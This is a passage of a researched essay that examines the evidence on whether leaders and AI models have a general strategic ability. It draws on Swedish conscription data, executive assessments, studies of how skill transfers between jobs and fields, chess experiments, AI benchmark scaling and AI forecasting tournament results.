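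Few researchers have compared play in these games with decisions at work. Gill and Rosokha describe one exception, in which Han and colleagues (2026) gave petrol station managers a version of the game with numbers from 11 to 20. Managers with higher cognitive skill charged higher prices. Han and colleagues' explanation is that level-2 managers expect rivals to respond to a price cut, while level-1 managers don't. Pricing petrol is a real strategic decision with a real opponent, but managers make it repeatedly in the same market and get quick feedback on the result.

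## Intelligence, personality and tests of strategic thinking in leaders

We can better judge whether strategic skill adds anything to intelligence and personality if we know how far leaders stand out on ordinary tests of those traits, and whether tests designed to measure strategic thinking predict leaders' results better than those tests do.

### Swedish leaders at 18

Sweden has unusually good data, because its army used to test nearly every man at about 18, long before anyone knew who would become a leader. A written test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each man and gave higher marks for independence, persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Economists call the interview score "noncognitive ability".

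In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results of 1.3 million men with company registers for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them had run a company. The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company (assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) compared with other men.

| Trait at 18 | Share of men with a lower value |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 83% |
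| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |

The combined figure gives each trait the weight that best predicts who becomes a chief executive: 58 percent for noncognitive ability, 31 percent for intelligence and 12 percent for height.

The 83rd percentile is an IQ of about 114, which is high but not rare. The large-company executives stood out more for their personality than for their intelligence. Fewer than a fifth of them were in the top 5 percent for intelligence, and as a group they scored slightly lower than doctors, lawyers and engineers.

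*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same army records to study men who stood for office between 1991 and 2010. Scores run from 1 to 9.

| Group | Intelligence | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The average member of parliament had an IQ of about 113, and mayors scored the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees. The table probably understates politicians' lead in leadership, because the leadership figure for "all men" leaves out roughly the bottom 40 percent in intelligence. Psychologists rated leadership only in men who had scored at least 5 for intelligence. Family background explains little of the pattern, since councillors' lead in intelligence over their own brothers was 70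 percent as large as their lead over the population.

Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure whether higher-scoring politicians governed better. Adams and colleagues found only weak links between the three traits and executives' results. The traits accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in the size of the companies that men ran and 9 percent of the variation in their pay. Among executives who had led more than one company, the traits explained at most 3 percent of the differences in their apparent effects on profitability and on policies such as borrowing. Higher intelligence was associated with slightly lower profitability, perhaps because struggling companies look for abler executives.

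The profitability result is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter, because Adams and colleagues estimated each executive's effect in much the same way as Bertrand and Schoar, and such estimates may mostly reflect luck.

### Why leaders are only moderately bright

Leaders' moderate scores are compatible with a large effect of intelligence on who becomes a leader. If scores follow a bell curve, the lead of a selected group on any one trait is:

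average lead on the trait = correlation between the trait and whatever decides selection × average lead on whatever decides selection

Suppose one man in 10,000 gets to run a large company, which is close to the Swedish rate. If intelligence alone decided who got the job, these men would have an average IQ of 159, because the top 1 in 10,000 on a bell curve average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean.

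Suppose that the job depends equally on 16 unrelated things. Intelligence is one, and the others include temperament, wanting the job, family contacts and working at the right company when the post opens up. Each then has a correlation of 0.25 (1/√16) with the total. The chosen men would average 0.25 × 3.96 = 0.99 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 115, almost the same as the real figure.

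Intelligence still makes a big difference in this example. A man with an IQ of 130 has about 4.4 chances in 10,000 of getting the job, compared with 0.6 for a man with an IQ of 100. Most of the chosen men have IQs below 130 only because so few men score that high.

The chosen men also differ in intelligence almost as much as everyone else, with a standard deviation of 14.5 IQ points compared with 15. But those with lower scores had to make up for them with other strengths, as with the decathletes, so intelligence could predict results poorly among chief executives even if all of them would do better with more of it.

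The Swedish data fit the idea that many things decide who leads. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive, and about 18,000 of them were managers in companies. The ratios that Adams and colleagues give imply that no more than about 70 of those managers, or 1 in 250, ran a large company. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain this, because they had already chosen careers in management. Strategic skill could be part of what the others lacked, but so could experience, contacts and luck.

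Willingness to serve probably matters more in politics. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, people enter politics if their enjoyment of it, plus the chance of a well-paid post, outweighs the damage to their private careers. Able people have more to lose, so if parties picked at random from those willing to serve, politicians would be less able than average. They are more able than average, so Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that parties select for ability. Candidates nearer the top of the parties' lists also had higher scores, which supports this conclusion. Higher pay may also help. Where mayors' pay was one standard deviation higher relative to local incomes, the candidates at the top of the lists scored 0.19 standard deviations higher for intelligence and 0.28 higher for leadership.

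### Interviews with executive candidates

An army test taken at 18 can't measure what people learn later. The consulting firm ghSMART assesses candidates for top jobs, mostly for investors considering buying a company. An interviewer spends four hours going through the candidate's life from childhood onwards, asks for examples of what the candidate did, and grades about 30 characteristics.

Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012), in *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, analysed assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive. Candidates who had high grades for one characteristic tended to have high grades for the others, as with scores on mental tests. The common factor, which they call general ability, had loadings from 0.33 for integrity to 0.68 for efficiency. A second factor contrasted interpersonal skills, such as listening and teamwork, with "execution" skills, such as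 speed and persistence.

Kaplan and colleagues report that general ability captured 53 percent of the variation. This must mean 53 percent of the variation that the characteristics share, because even the highest loading, 0.68, accounts for only 46 percent (0.68²) of the variation in a characteristic.

General ability predicted success in buyouts, where investors take control of an established company. Executives one standard deviation higher in general ability were about 28 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by the investors. Those who leaned towards interpersonal skills and away from execution were about 18 points less likely to succeed. In young companies backed by venture capital, general ability did not reliably predict success, perhaps because these companies depend more on the business idea or on chance.

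These links are much stronger than any in the Swedish data, but they rest on few cases. The investors gave a verdict on only 81 of the 224 executives who got or kept the job, and they may have been inclined to see success in people the assessment had praised. The link also appeared when Kaplan and colleagues added public information, such as bankruptcies and stock market flotations, but they still used the investors' verdict wherever there was one.

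The general factor may come partly from the interviewers. One interviewer gave each candidate all 30 grades after a single conversation, so a good overall impression could raise every grade and make unrelated abilities look related. For the same reason, the high internal consistency of the execution and interpersonal grades (0.85 and 0.82) doesn't show that a second interviewer would have agreed.

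Later studies with more candidates found a factor that sounds like strategic skill. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) identified four factors in 2,603 assessments, and *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) found the same four in 4,939. The fourth contrasts strategic vision, creativity and "brainpower" with attention to detail and holding people accountable. It accounts for only 3.9 percent of the variation in grades, but Decressin and colleagues caution that a factor's share of the variation doesn't show how much it matters for any particular outcome.

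A bigger problem is that the grades may not measure strategic skill. In ghSMART's guidelines, candidates show strategic vision if they can see the big picture and communicate it inspiringly, so someone could get the top grade without ever having outwitted a competitor. Interviewers judge brainpower partly from school grades and college admission tests, so the factor also overlaps with intelligence. Because the factor contrasts vision with attention to detail, a candidate who is excellent at both may score no higher than one who is mediocre at both.

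There is little evidence that this factor predicts results. Strategic vision is not among the eight characteristics that Kaplan and colleagues link to success in buyouts, which include efficiency, persistence and high standards. The factor does help to predict careers. In the 2016 draft of *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen report that candidates for other jobs were more likely to become chief executives later if they scored higher on general ability, execution, charisma and strategy. But promotion is a poor measure of performance, because companies tended to hire candidates with better interpersonal skills, which did not predict success in the buyouts.

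### Tacit knowledge

The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that intelligence tests don't measure the practical know-how people pick up from experience, which he called tacit knowledge. His team worked with the US Army to design a test of this knowledge for officers who command platoons, companies and battalions. Each question describes a problem a commander might face and lists possible responses. Officers rate how good each response is, and their scores depend on how closely their ratings match those of expert officers.

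Under this scoring, officers lose marks when they correctly reject a mistaken belief that the experts share, so a strategist far better than the experts might get a mediocre score.

Accounts differ on how well the test predicts performance. A summary published by James Madison University gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with job performance. The Army's main validation report, *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues), instead describes a "complex relationship" between officers' scores and ratings of their effectiveness, which differed between the three levels of command. The ratings are also a problem, because people in different positions have different views of what makes a leader effective, according to *Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders* (Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues). Tests in this format often have reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, which would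 weaken any correlation.

Sternberg's team also reported that adding tacit knowledge to a test of verbal reasoning slightly improved the prediction of effectiveness ratings. This kind of improvement is the right kind of evidence for a separate skill, but a verbal test measures only part of general intelligence, so intelligence could still explain some of the improvement. The test also covers no rank above battalion commanders, who lead several hundred soldiers, and the team measured success by other people's opinions rather than by victories.

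Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who studies intelligence at work, attacked Sternberg's research programme on practical intelligence in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). She argued that its claims rested on a few small studies, often of highly selected people such as Yale students, among whom intelligence varies too little to predict much. In her view, tacit knowledge is a form of job knowledge, which people gain through experience and more intelligent people gain faster.

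Sternberg replied in the same journal that she had misrepresented his theory and ignored much of the evidence for it. He accepted that general intelligence predicts performance but denied that it is enough to explain success. His team had found, for instance, that Kenyan children who knew more about herbal medicines tended to do worse on tests of school vocabulary.

The Kenyan result shows that useful knowledge can be unrelated, or even negatively related, to school ability. A general strategic skill would require that people who are good at acquiring one kind of practical knowledge are good at acquiring others, which the result doesn't show. The Army needed a separate test for each level of command, which suggests that much of the knowledge is specific to the job.

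Sternberg's colleague Richard Wagner found the best evidence for something more general. He gave undergraduates two tests of tacit knowledge, one for business managers and one for academic psychologists, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.58. But the students had done neither job, so the correlation probably reflects common sense or skill at this type of test more than lessons learned from experience.

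### Jaques's time spans

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst and management theorist, thought that the best measure of a leader's capacity was the longest time span they could manage. He defined the time span of a job as the longest period for which its holder must work towards a goal using their own judgment. On his scale, the simplest jobs have time spans of less than three months, and running one of the largest corporations has a time span of 20 years or more. He believed that the longest time span a person can manage grows with age along a predictable curve.

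Assessors estimate this capacity by interviewing a person and judging how complex their reasoning is. Gillian Stamp, who worked with Jaques, followed managers for several years after such interviews and reported correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 between the levels she had predicted and the levels they reached.

Hardly any psychological test predicts careers that well, so the figures need independent confirmation, and there is little of it. If employers promoted people partly because of their assessments, the predictions were partly self-fulfilling. The level a manager reaches also doesn't measure how well their organization does. Jaques reported high agreement between trained assessors, which would show that they apply the same rules but not that the rules identify good leaders.

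Complex reasoning in an interview is also close to what intelligence tests measure. To show that time span predicts anything beyond intelligence, researchers would have to give managers both assessments and compare the scores with the managers' later results. Even then, planning over a long horizon is only part of strategy. A manager may handle a 20-year construction programme very well but do badly against a rival who changes plans every week.

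### Running a simulated town

In the best-known experiment by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town in a computer simulation. The simulation included a factory, shops and housing, and had more than 2,000 interacting variables. The participants had almost unlimited power and only a vague instruction to look after the town's wellbeing. Some made the town prosper, while others ruined it by fixing one problem at a time and ignoring side effects.

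Performance in running the town had almost no correlation with intelligence test scores, which seemed to show that managing a complex system is a separate ability. But noise could also explain the low correlation. Ten years in one town amount to a single case, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. The goal was also so vague that two people could both do well by their own standards and get very different scores.

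Later research found a much closer link. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. If the simulations had a reliability of 0.5 and the intelligence tests 0.8 (illustrative figures), measurement error would reduce a true correlation of 0.68 to 0.43. The two abilities would then share about 46 percent of their variation, which leaves room for a separate skill but much less than Dörner's experiment suggested. The correlation was higher for newer tests, in which people control several small systems one after another. These tests give more observations per person, so measurement error probably explains part of the apparent independence from intelligence in older studies.

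Danner and colleagues (2011) found that employees' performance in a simulated clothing factory helped to predict their supervisors' ratings, even after allowing for intelligence. However, ratings of ordinary employees are very different from results at the top of an organization, and most other studies of such simulations have used students.

The simulations also lack opponents. The town of Lohhausen can go bankrupt, but no rival mayor studies the player's habits and tries to exploit them. Laboratory games have such opponents but last only a few moves. A test closer to strategy would need many people to play long contests against one another in several different simulated worlds.

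## Whether strategic skill transfers between organizations and fields

If strategic skill is a general trait, people who have it should keep getting good results when they change jobs. Transfer means the carrying over of skill gained in one setting to a different one. It is more plausible for some moves than for others:

| Move | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| To a similar post | A mayor takes over another city | Colleagues and local conditions |
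| To another organization | A manager leaves to run a competitor | Also procedures, culture and products |
| To another industry | The head of a bank takes over an airline | Also customers, rivals and regulations |
| To another field | A general becomes president | Also the goals, the opponents and the means of beating them |

### How hiring on past success distorts the evidence

Boards hire executives who have recently done well, and part of any good record is luck that won't repeat. Suppose that executives' records have a reliability of 0.3, and that a board hires someone whose results were two standard deviations above average. Even if all of this person's skill transfers, the expected result in the new job is only 0.6 standard deviations above average (0.3 × 2), and the drop will make it look as if the skill did not transfer.

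A better method is to follow many people who moved and see whether those with the best results in the first job also had the best results in the second. If skill varies equally in both jobs, then for each point by which results in the first job beat expectations, results in the second should beat them by:

slope = reliability of the first record × correlation between skill in the two jobs

With a reliability of 0.3, a slope of 0.3 would therefore mean complete transfer.

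Comparing experienced appointees with novices creates a different bias. If boards favour experience, an experienced candidate can get the job with less ability than a novice would need. Experienced appointees will then be less able on average than novice appointees, even if experience itself helps.

### From one city to another

The Chinese Communist Party often moves mayors and local party secretaries between cities. In *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, Yao and Zhang (2011) studied 2,138 of these leaders in 312 cities from 1994 to 2010, including 321 who served in more than one city. They used the leaders who moved to compare cities: if growth under the same leader was 2 percentage points higher in one city than in another, they attributed the difference to the city. They could then adjust for that difference when comparing the other leaders of the two cities.

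Leaders whose first city grew faster than expected tended to see the same in their second. The slope relating growth in the second city to growth in the first was 0.356 in the 2014 version of the paper, which left out terms in office of only one year, and 0.680 in the version published in 2015. Bertrand and Schoar's figure for executives who changed companies was 0.31.

These slopes are suspiciously high. A national leader's four-year growth record had a reliability of about 0.26, so if Chinese cities' records are about as noisy, even complete transfer would produce a slope of only about 0.26. Provincial booms may explain part of the excess, because the model adjusts only for national conditions and most leaders moved between cities in the same province (only 34 of the 321 served in two provinces). In the 2014 version, Yao and Zhang checked whether the new city was already growing unusually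 fast before the leader arrived. They found a slope of 0.151, which was not significant, but the estimate seems too imprecise to rule out a trend almost as strong as the supposed transfer.

Their estimates of individual leaders' effects are also implausibly spread out. The standard deviation is 11 percentage points of growth a year, about eight times Easterly and Pennings's figure for national leaders, so most of the spread must be error.

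Selection may be a smaller problem here than among executives. The economist Michael Wiebe, quoted in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), collected data on politicians at the same level and found no correlation between economic growth and promotion. If the Party doesn't promote leaders for fast growth, those who moved were not just the lucky ones. The study is therefore modest evidence that something carries over between very similar posts. It may not all be skill, since an official who exaggerates growth figures in one city can do the same in the next.

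### From one company to another

General Electric was famous for training managers, and other companies competed to hire them. In *Are Leaders Portable?*, a 2006 Harvard Business Review article, Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria followed 20 former GE executives who left to lead other companies. Investors expected their skill to transfer. According to the trade publication Workforce, 17 of the 20 appointments, made between 1989 and 2001, raised the new company's share price at once, and the average gain in market value across the group was $1.1 billion.

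The companies' later returns, adjusted for industry, size and volatility, ranged from more than 60 percent a year above expectations to 30 percent below, according to the recruiter's blog post *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012). Groysberg and colleagues concluded that even the best managers succeed only where their skills fit the new company's needs. They distinguished five kinds of skill: general management, strategic expertise, knowledge of an industry, working relationships and knowledge of one company. They used "strategic expertise" to mean experience of a particular task, such as cutting costs or managing growth. On this view, strategic skill is specific to a task rather than general, so someone who is excellent at shrinking a company may be bad at expanding one.

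But luck could produce a range almost as wide. If luck alone moves a company's adjusted return by 35 points in a typical year (an illustrative figure), it moves a three-year average by about 20. The best of 20 companies would then typically be about 38 points above average and the worst about 38 below. With so few cases and five kinds of skill to choose from, a researcher could also easily find a mismatch that seems to explain each failure.

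*Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) is a larger study of whether having been a chief executive before helps in the job. It covers 501 people who were running America's largest listed companies in 2005, 98 of whom had already led another company. It measures performance by return on assets and return on sales, relative to the industry, over the three years after the appointment. The table compares experienced chief executives with first-time ones, adjusting for the company's earlier performance and other differences.

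| Earlier experience as chief executive | People | Difference in performance (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 98 | −0.21 | Borderline |
| Moved directly from the earlier post | 57 | −0.29 | Yes |
| Held another job in between | 41 | −0.13 | No |
| At a company of similar size | 30 | −0.54 | Yes |
| At a company of different size | 68 | −0.09 | No |
| In the same industry | 79 | −0.23 | Yes |
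| In a different industry | 19 | −0.13 | No |

Hamori and Koyuncu attribute the pattern to negative transfer, in which old habits interfere with learning a new job. The risk may be especially high at similar companies, where people are tempted to repeat what worked before. But among the 98 experienced executives, only the difference in company size remained significant, and that result is based on 30 people. Selection could also explain it. Someone who moves to a much larger company has probably impressed the new board, while someone who moves to a company of similar size may have been doing less well.

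Other studies agree that experience brings little benefit:

- Elsaid, Wang and Davidson, in *Does experience matter?* (2011), found that large companies that hired former chief executives had lower returns on assets and more debt afterwards, although their share returns rose. They suspected that struggling companies were more likely to make such hires. Hamori and Koyuncu found no sign of this in their own sample.
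- Bragaw and Misangyi (2015) examined 654 appointments between 2001 and 2004. Experienced chief executives earned more than others, but shareholders tended not to benefit.
- Spencer Stuart's *Predicting CEO success*, by a firm that recruits executives, covers 855 chief executives over 20 years and reports higher shareholder returns under those in the role for the first time.

Boards don't seem to get better at choosing chief executives with practice either. *Do boards learn to hire?* (Boivie, 2025) found that boards whose members had appointed chief executives before chose slightly worse performers.

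These comparisons of averages can't show whether chief executives who excelled at their first company also excelled at their second. Bertrand and Schoar tested this, but later work cast doubt on their results.

The clearest evidence that performance depends on an organization comes from Wall Street analysts, who research companies for investors. In a 2008 study, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that star analysts who changed employers did worse for at least five years. Regression to the mean would produce some decline, since they were stars when they moved, but it would affect all of them. Those who brought their teams with them, or who joined a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline. This difference suggests that colleagues and resources had produced part of the stars' success.

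### From one industry to another

Companies pay more for chief executives with varied careers. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012), in *Generalists versus Specialists*, studied 4,451 chief executives of US companies between 1993 and 2007. They rated each person's career on an index with five components: the number of positions, companies and industries the person had worked in, whether they had been a chief executive elsewhere, and whether they had worked for a conglomerate. Those above the median earned 19 percent more than comparable specialists, or nearly a million dollars a year. The premium was larger for difficult tasks such as restructurings and acquisitions. In a Suffolk University study reported by strategy+business, chief executives hired from another industry also earned more than those hired from the same one.

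Higher pay is weak evidence of transferable skill. A person whom many industries want to hire can negotiate higher pay without producing better results, and Custódio and colleagues found no significant relationship between the index and company performance. Betzer and colleagues report that the worse share price reactions to generalists' unexpected departures matched later changes in the companies' operating performance, so investors were not just reacting to a reputation. This is better evidence than pay because the departures had nothing to do with performance. It suggests that a varied career has some benefit, but doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from strategic skill.

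### From one field to another

Benmelech and Frydman studied US chief executives who had served in the military. Compared with other chief executives, these executives invested less, were less likely to be involved in fraud, and did better when their industry was in a downturn. The study relied on large differences in rates of military service between men born in different years, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect the kind of person who enlists.

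This method can't show why particular companies hired veterans. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Military CEOs* (2014) acknowledges that cautious and honest companies may have preferred them. Too few companies switched between veterans and other chief executives to compare the same company under both. Most veterans had also never commanded an army, so the study can address the effects of military service but not whether good commanders make good executives.

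There is more research on businesspeople in politics, and some of it uses close elections. When a candidate with a business background wins or loses by a handful of votes, the outcome is nearly random, so researchers can compare places where such candidates barely won with places where they barely lost. The results are mixed:

- Kirkland (2021) found that business owners and executives who became mayors of US cities spent more on infrastructure and less on redistribution, without changing the overall size of the budget.
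- Beach and Jones (2016) found that electing candidates with business experience to Californian city councils had no detectable effect on city finances.
- Szakonyi (2021) found that Russian politicians from business spent more on roads but did not reduce deficits, and awarded contracts less competitively.

Neumeier (2018) found a more favourable result for US state governors, with annual income growth about 0.6 percentage points higher under former business leaders. The study matched governors on observable circumstances instead of using close elections, so the difference may have arisen because states with better prospects were more likely to elect businesspeople. Berry and Fowler found no sign that governors affect income.

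A political leader's background, like a corporate executive's, may influence what they try to do more than how well they do it. Horowitz and Stam (2014) found that national leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start armed conflicts, but this finding does not show whether they were good at winning them.

All of these studies compare people from one field with people from another. To test for a general trait, researchers would have to rank generals or executives by skill in their first field and check whether the best of them did better in politics than the rest. Individual careers can't replace such a study, because some suggest that skill transfers and others suggest that it doesn't. Ulysses S. Grant led the Union armies to victory in the American Civil War, but his presidency was full of scandals and he lost his savings to a dishonest business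 partner. Historians rate Dwight Eisenhower highly as both a general and a president, although Easterly and Pennings's estimate of his effect on growth was negative.

### Chess and far transfer

Psychologists call it near transfer when practice at one task improves performance on a similar task, and far transfer when it improves performance on a very different one. Chess is a useful test case because players spend years practising how to outthink an opponent and have precise ratings of their skill.

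In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. Children who took lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than others in mathematics, reading and cognitive tests. But few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so excitement or extra attention could have produced the gains. In a review the next year, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training showed smaller effects. In 2019, they and their colleagues combined earlier reviews of several kinds of cognitive training and estimated that far transfer was zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. A trial in 100 English primary schools also found that a year of chess lessons had no effect on mathematics results one year after the lessons ended.

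After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a chess master can put most of the pieces back in the right places from memory. If the pieces are placed randomly, the master does barely better than a beginner. Much of a master's skill therefore consists of recognizing familiar chess patterns, which are of no use in a negotiation or a price war.

This is strong evidence that chess lessons don't improve people's thinking in general, but it isn't strong evidence against a general strategic trait. People could differ in a lasting ability that helps in every strategic field, even if no training in one field improves it. Height, for example, helps in both basketball and volleyball, although practising basketball makes nobody taller. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests, probably because people who would score higher anyway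 are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

### Chess players in unfamiliar games

Economists have tested whether expert players reason better in simple games they have never practised. In one, the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot of money or passing. Whoever has the last turn should take the money, so the other player should take it one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. If both players reason this way and expect each other to, the first player takes the money at once. Most people pass, and both players usually end up with more money as a result.

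In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped the centipede game at the first opportunity, as did all the grandmasters, while students rarely did. But in 2011, Levitt, List and Sadoff found that chess players almost never stopped at that point.

The conflict is partly about what the game measures. A player who understands the logic should still pass if the opponent is likely to pass too, so stopping late is not necessarily a mistake. Levitt and colleagues therefore added a game without this problem. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and every lower multiple of ten. Many chess players worked this out, but those who did were no more likely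 than the others to stop early in the centipede game.

Chess players also have no obvious advantage in games that depend on guessing what others will do. Bühren and Frank (2012) had more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to grandmasters, guess a fraction of the average guess. The grandmasters played much like everyone else, even against opponents of their own strength. Results for other experts conflict. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that professional footballers played a card game modelled on penalty kicks almost perfectly, but Levitt, List and Reiley found no such skill among American footballers or professional poker and bridge players.

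Chess expertise seems to carry over more to puzzles with a definite solution than to judging other people. This fits the low correlations between people's performance in different laboratory games.

### Three explanations of partial transfer

When success does carry over between jobs, there are three main explanations.

**General intelligence.** Intelligence helps in almost any job, but it can explain only weak transfer of skill between strategic fields. Its corrected correlation with forecasting accuracy is about 0.3. If it correlated that strongly with skill in each of two fields, it would produce a correlation of only 0.09 between people's skill in one field and their skill in the other.

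**Social and organizational skills**, such as choosing staff, running meetings and winning people's trust, are useful in an army, a company and a government. This could explain why Swedish chief executives stood out more for their personality than for their intelligence, and why skill at chess, a solitary game, helps so little elsewhere. These skills are part of strategic skill as defined here. However, the star analysts' decline suggests that some of what looks like social skill is a relationship with particular colleagues, which people leave behind when they move to a new employer alone.

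**Reputation and resources.** A famous executive can attract investors, staff and favourable press coverage before making a single decision. The companies that hired the General Electric executives rose in value at once, by an average of $1.1 billion. Reputation may also have helped the Union captains who had better-paid occupations after the war. If reputation is what transfers, past success should help people get good jobs more than it helps them do those jobs well. Experienced chief executives fit this pattern, since they earn more without bringing shareholders better results.

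Reputation best explains why successful people keep getting important posts. It can't easily explain why companies' operations suffer when generalists leave unexpectedly, so social and organizational skills probably transfer too. Intelligence adds a little to both explanations. The evidence doesn't require a separate talent for strategy, but it can't rule one out, because no study measured reputation, social and organizational skills, and intelligence together in people who changed fields.

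### The missing study

A decisive study would follow the same people through repeated, scored tasks in several strategic fields. For example, 500 people might forecast political events, negotiate contracts, run simulated companies, command armies in war games and play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and well-timed betrayals. Everyone would start with the same resources and play under a pseudonym, to remove the effects of wealth and fame. Changing teammates each round would separate each player's skill from that of their teammates.

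Each task would need enough rounds to reach a reliability of about 0.7. A true correlation of 0.5 between two fields would then appear as 0.35, which a study of 500 people could easily distinguish from zero. Researchers would also have to measure intelligence, personality and experience with each kind of task well enough to tell whether strategic skill explained anything beyond them. Repeating the tasks a year later would show whether the differences between people last.

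The closest existing research covers only parts of this design. Forecasting tournaments have long records but one kind of task, laboratory games have several tasks but few rounds, and studies of executives involve real stakes but compare people who started with unequal resources. Even with the full study, researchers would have to follow participants' careers to learn whether the best players also succeed outside the game.

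## Whether AI systems show one general strategic ability

Researchers would need years to put 500 people through a series of strategic tasks, but they can test dozens of AI models on the same tasks within days. They can therefore test two things about AI models that nobody has settled about people, which are whether those who do well on one strategic task tend to do well on others, and whether a general score predicts performance on a new task.

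### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for AI models, such as science questions or programming problems. Old and new models have rarely taken the same ones, because a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results on one scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and fitted this formula:

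score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0 and 100 percent. Each AI model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues chose these numbers to bring the formula's scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only the gap between capability and difficulty matters, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and measured all other difficulties and capabilities from there.

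GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score 33 percent and GPT-5 should score 88 percent. If the difficulty were 3, GPT-4o would be expected to score 2 percent and GPT-5 26 percent.

Using one capability number per model, the formula accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicted a measure from outside the benchmarks, the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

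But the formula assumes a single ability, as did the model behind the one-hour forecasting test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe an AI model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse on one involving images. Ho and colleagues also cite a related analysis in which Greg Burnham found a second factor, nicknamed "Claudiness", which is strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

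Much of the general factor may reflect AI progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. The 179 models likewise span several years in which developers improved many abilities at once. Models released at about the same time differ much less. The ten best were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year.

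Range restriction applies here too. If the capabilities of models from the same period vary only a fifth as much as those of all models, and the formula's errors stay the same size, the share of variation the formula explains falls from 81 percent to about 15 percent. A general score could then distinguish this year's models from those of three years ago but poorly predict which of this year's models is better at a particular job.

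### Tests on real work

Giving AI models real work is a more direct way to compare them. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an article from the research organization Epoch AI, recommends testing how well AI can do tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, because benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks.

Leading models can score very differently on practical tests. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) reports July results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 16.1 percent of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. The projects involve no opponent, so these results are weak evidence about strategic ability.

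### Forecasting

AI forecasting has improved very fast. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one bot's results in three editions of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people that also admits bots. The bot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the third.

| Cup | Place among all forecasters | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
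| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot placed high partly because it answered many questions, while most people answer few. Everyone who beat it had answered most of the questions. Among people who answered that many, it beat only 14 in the first cup, 19 of 42 in the second and 21 of 54 in the third, so it never reached the top half of that group.

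Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, bots from 54 makers forecast 348 questions, and the professionals answered 96 of them. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and professionals answered 99 of them. A Metaculus graph discussed in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows that, as of May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of the site's users but was still far from that of the professionals.

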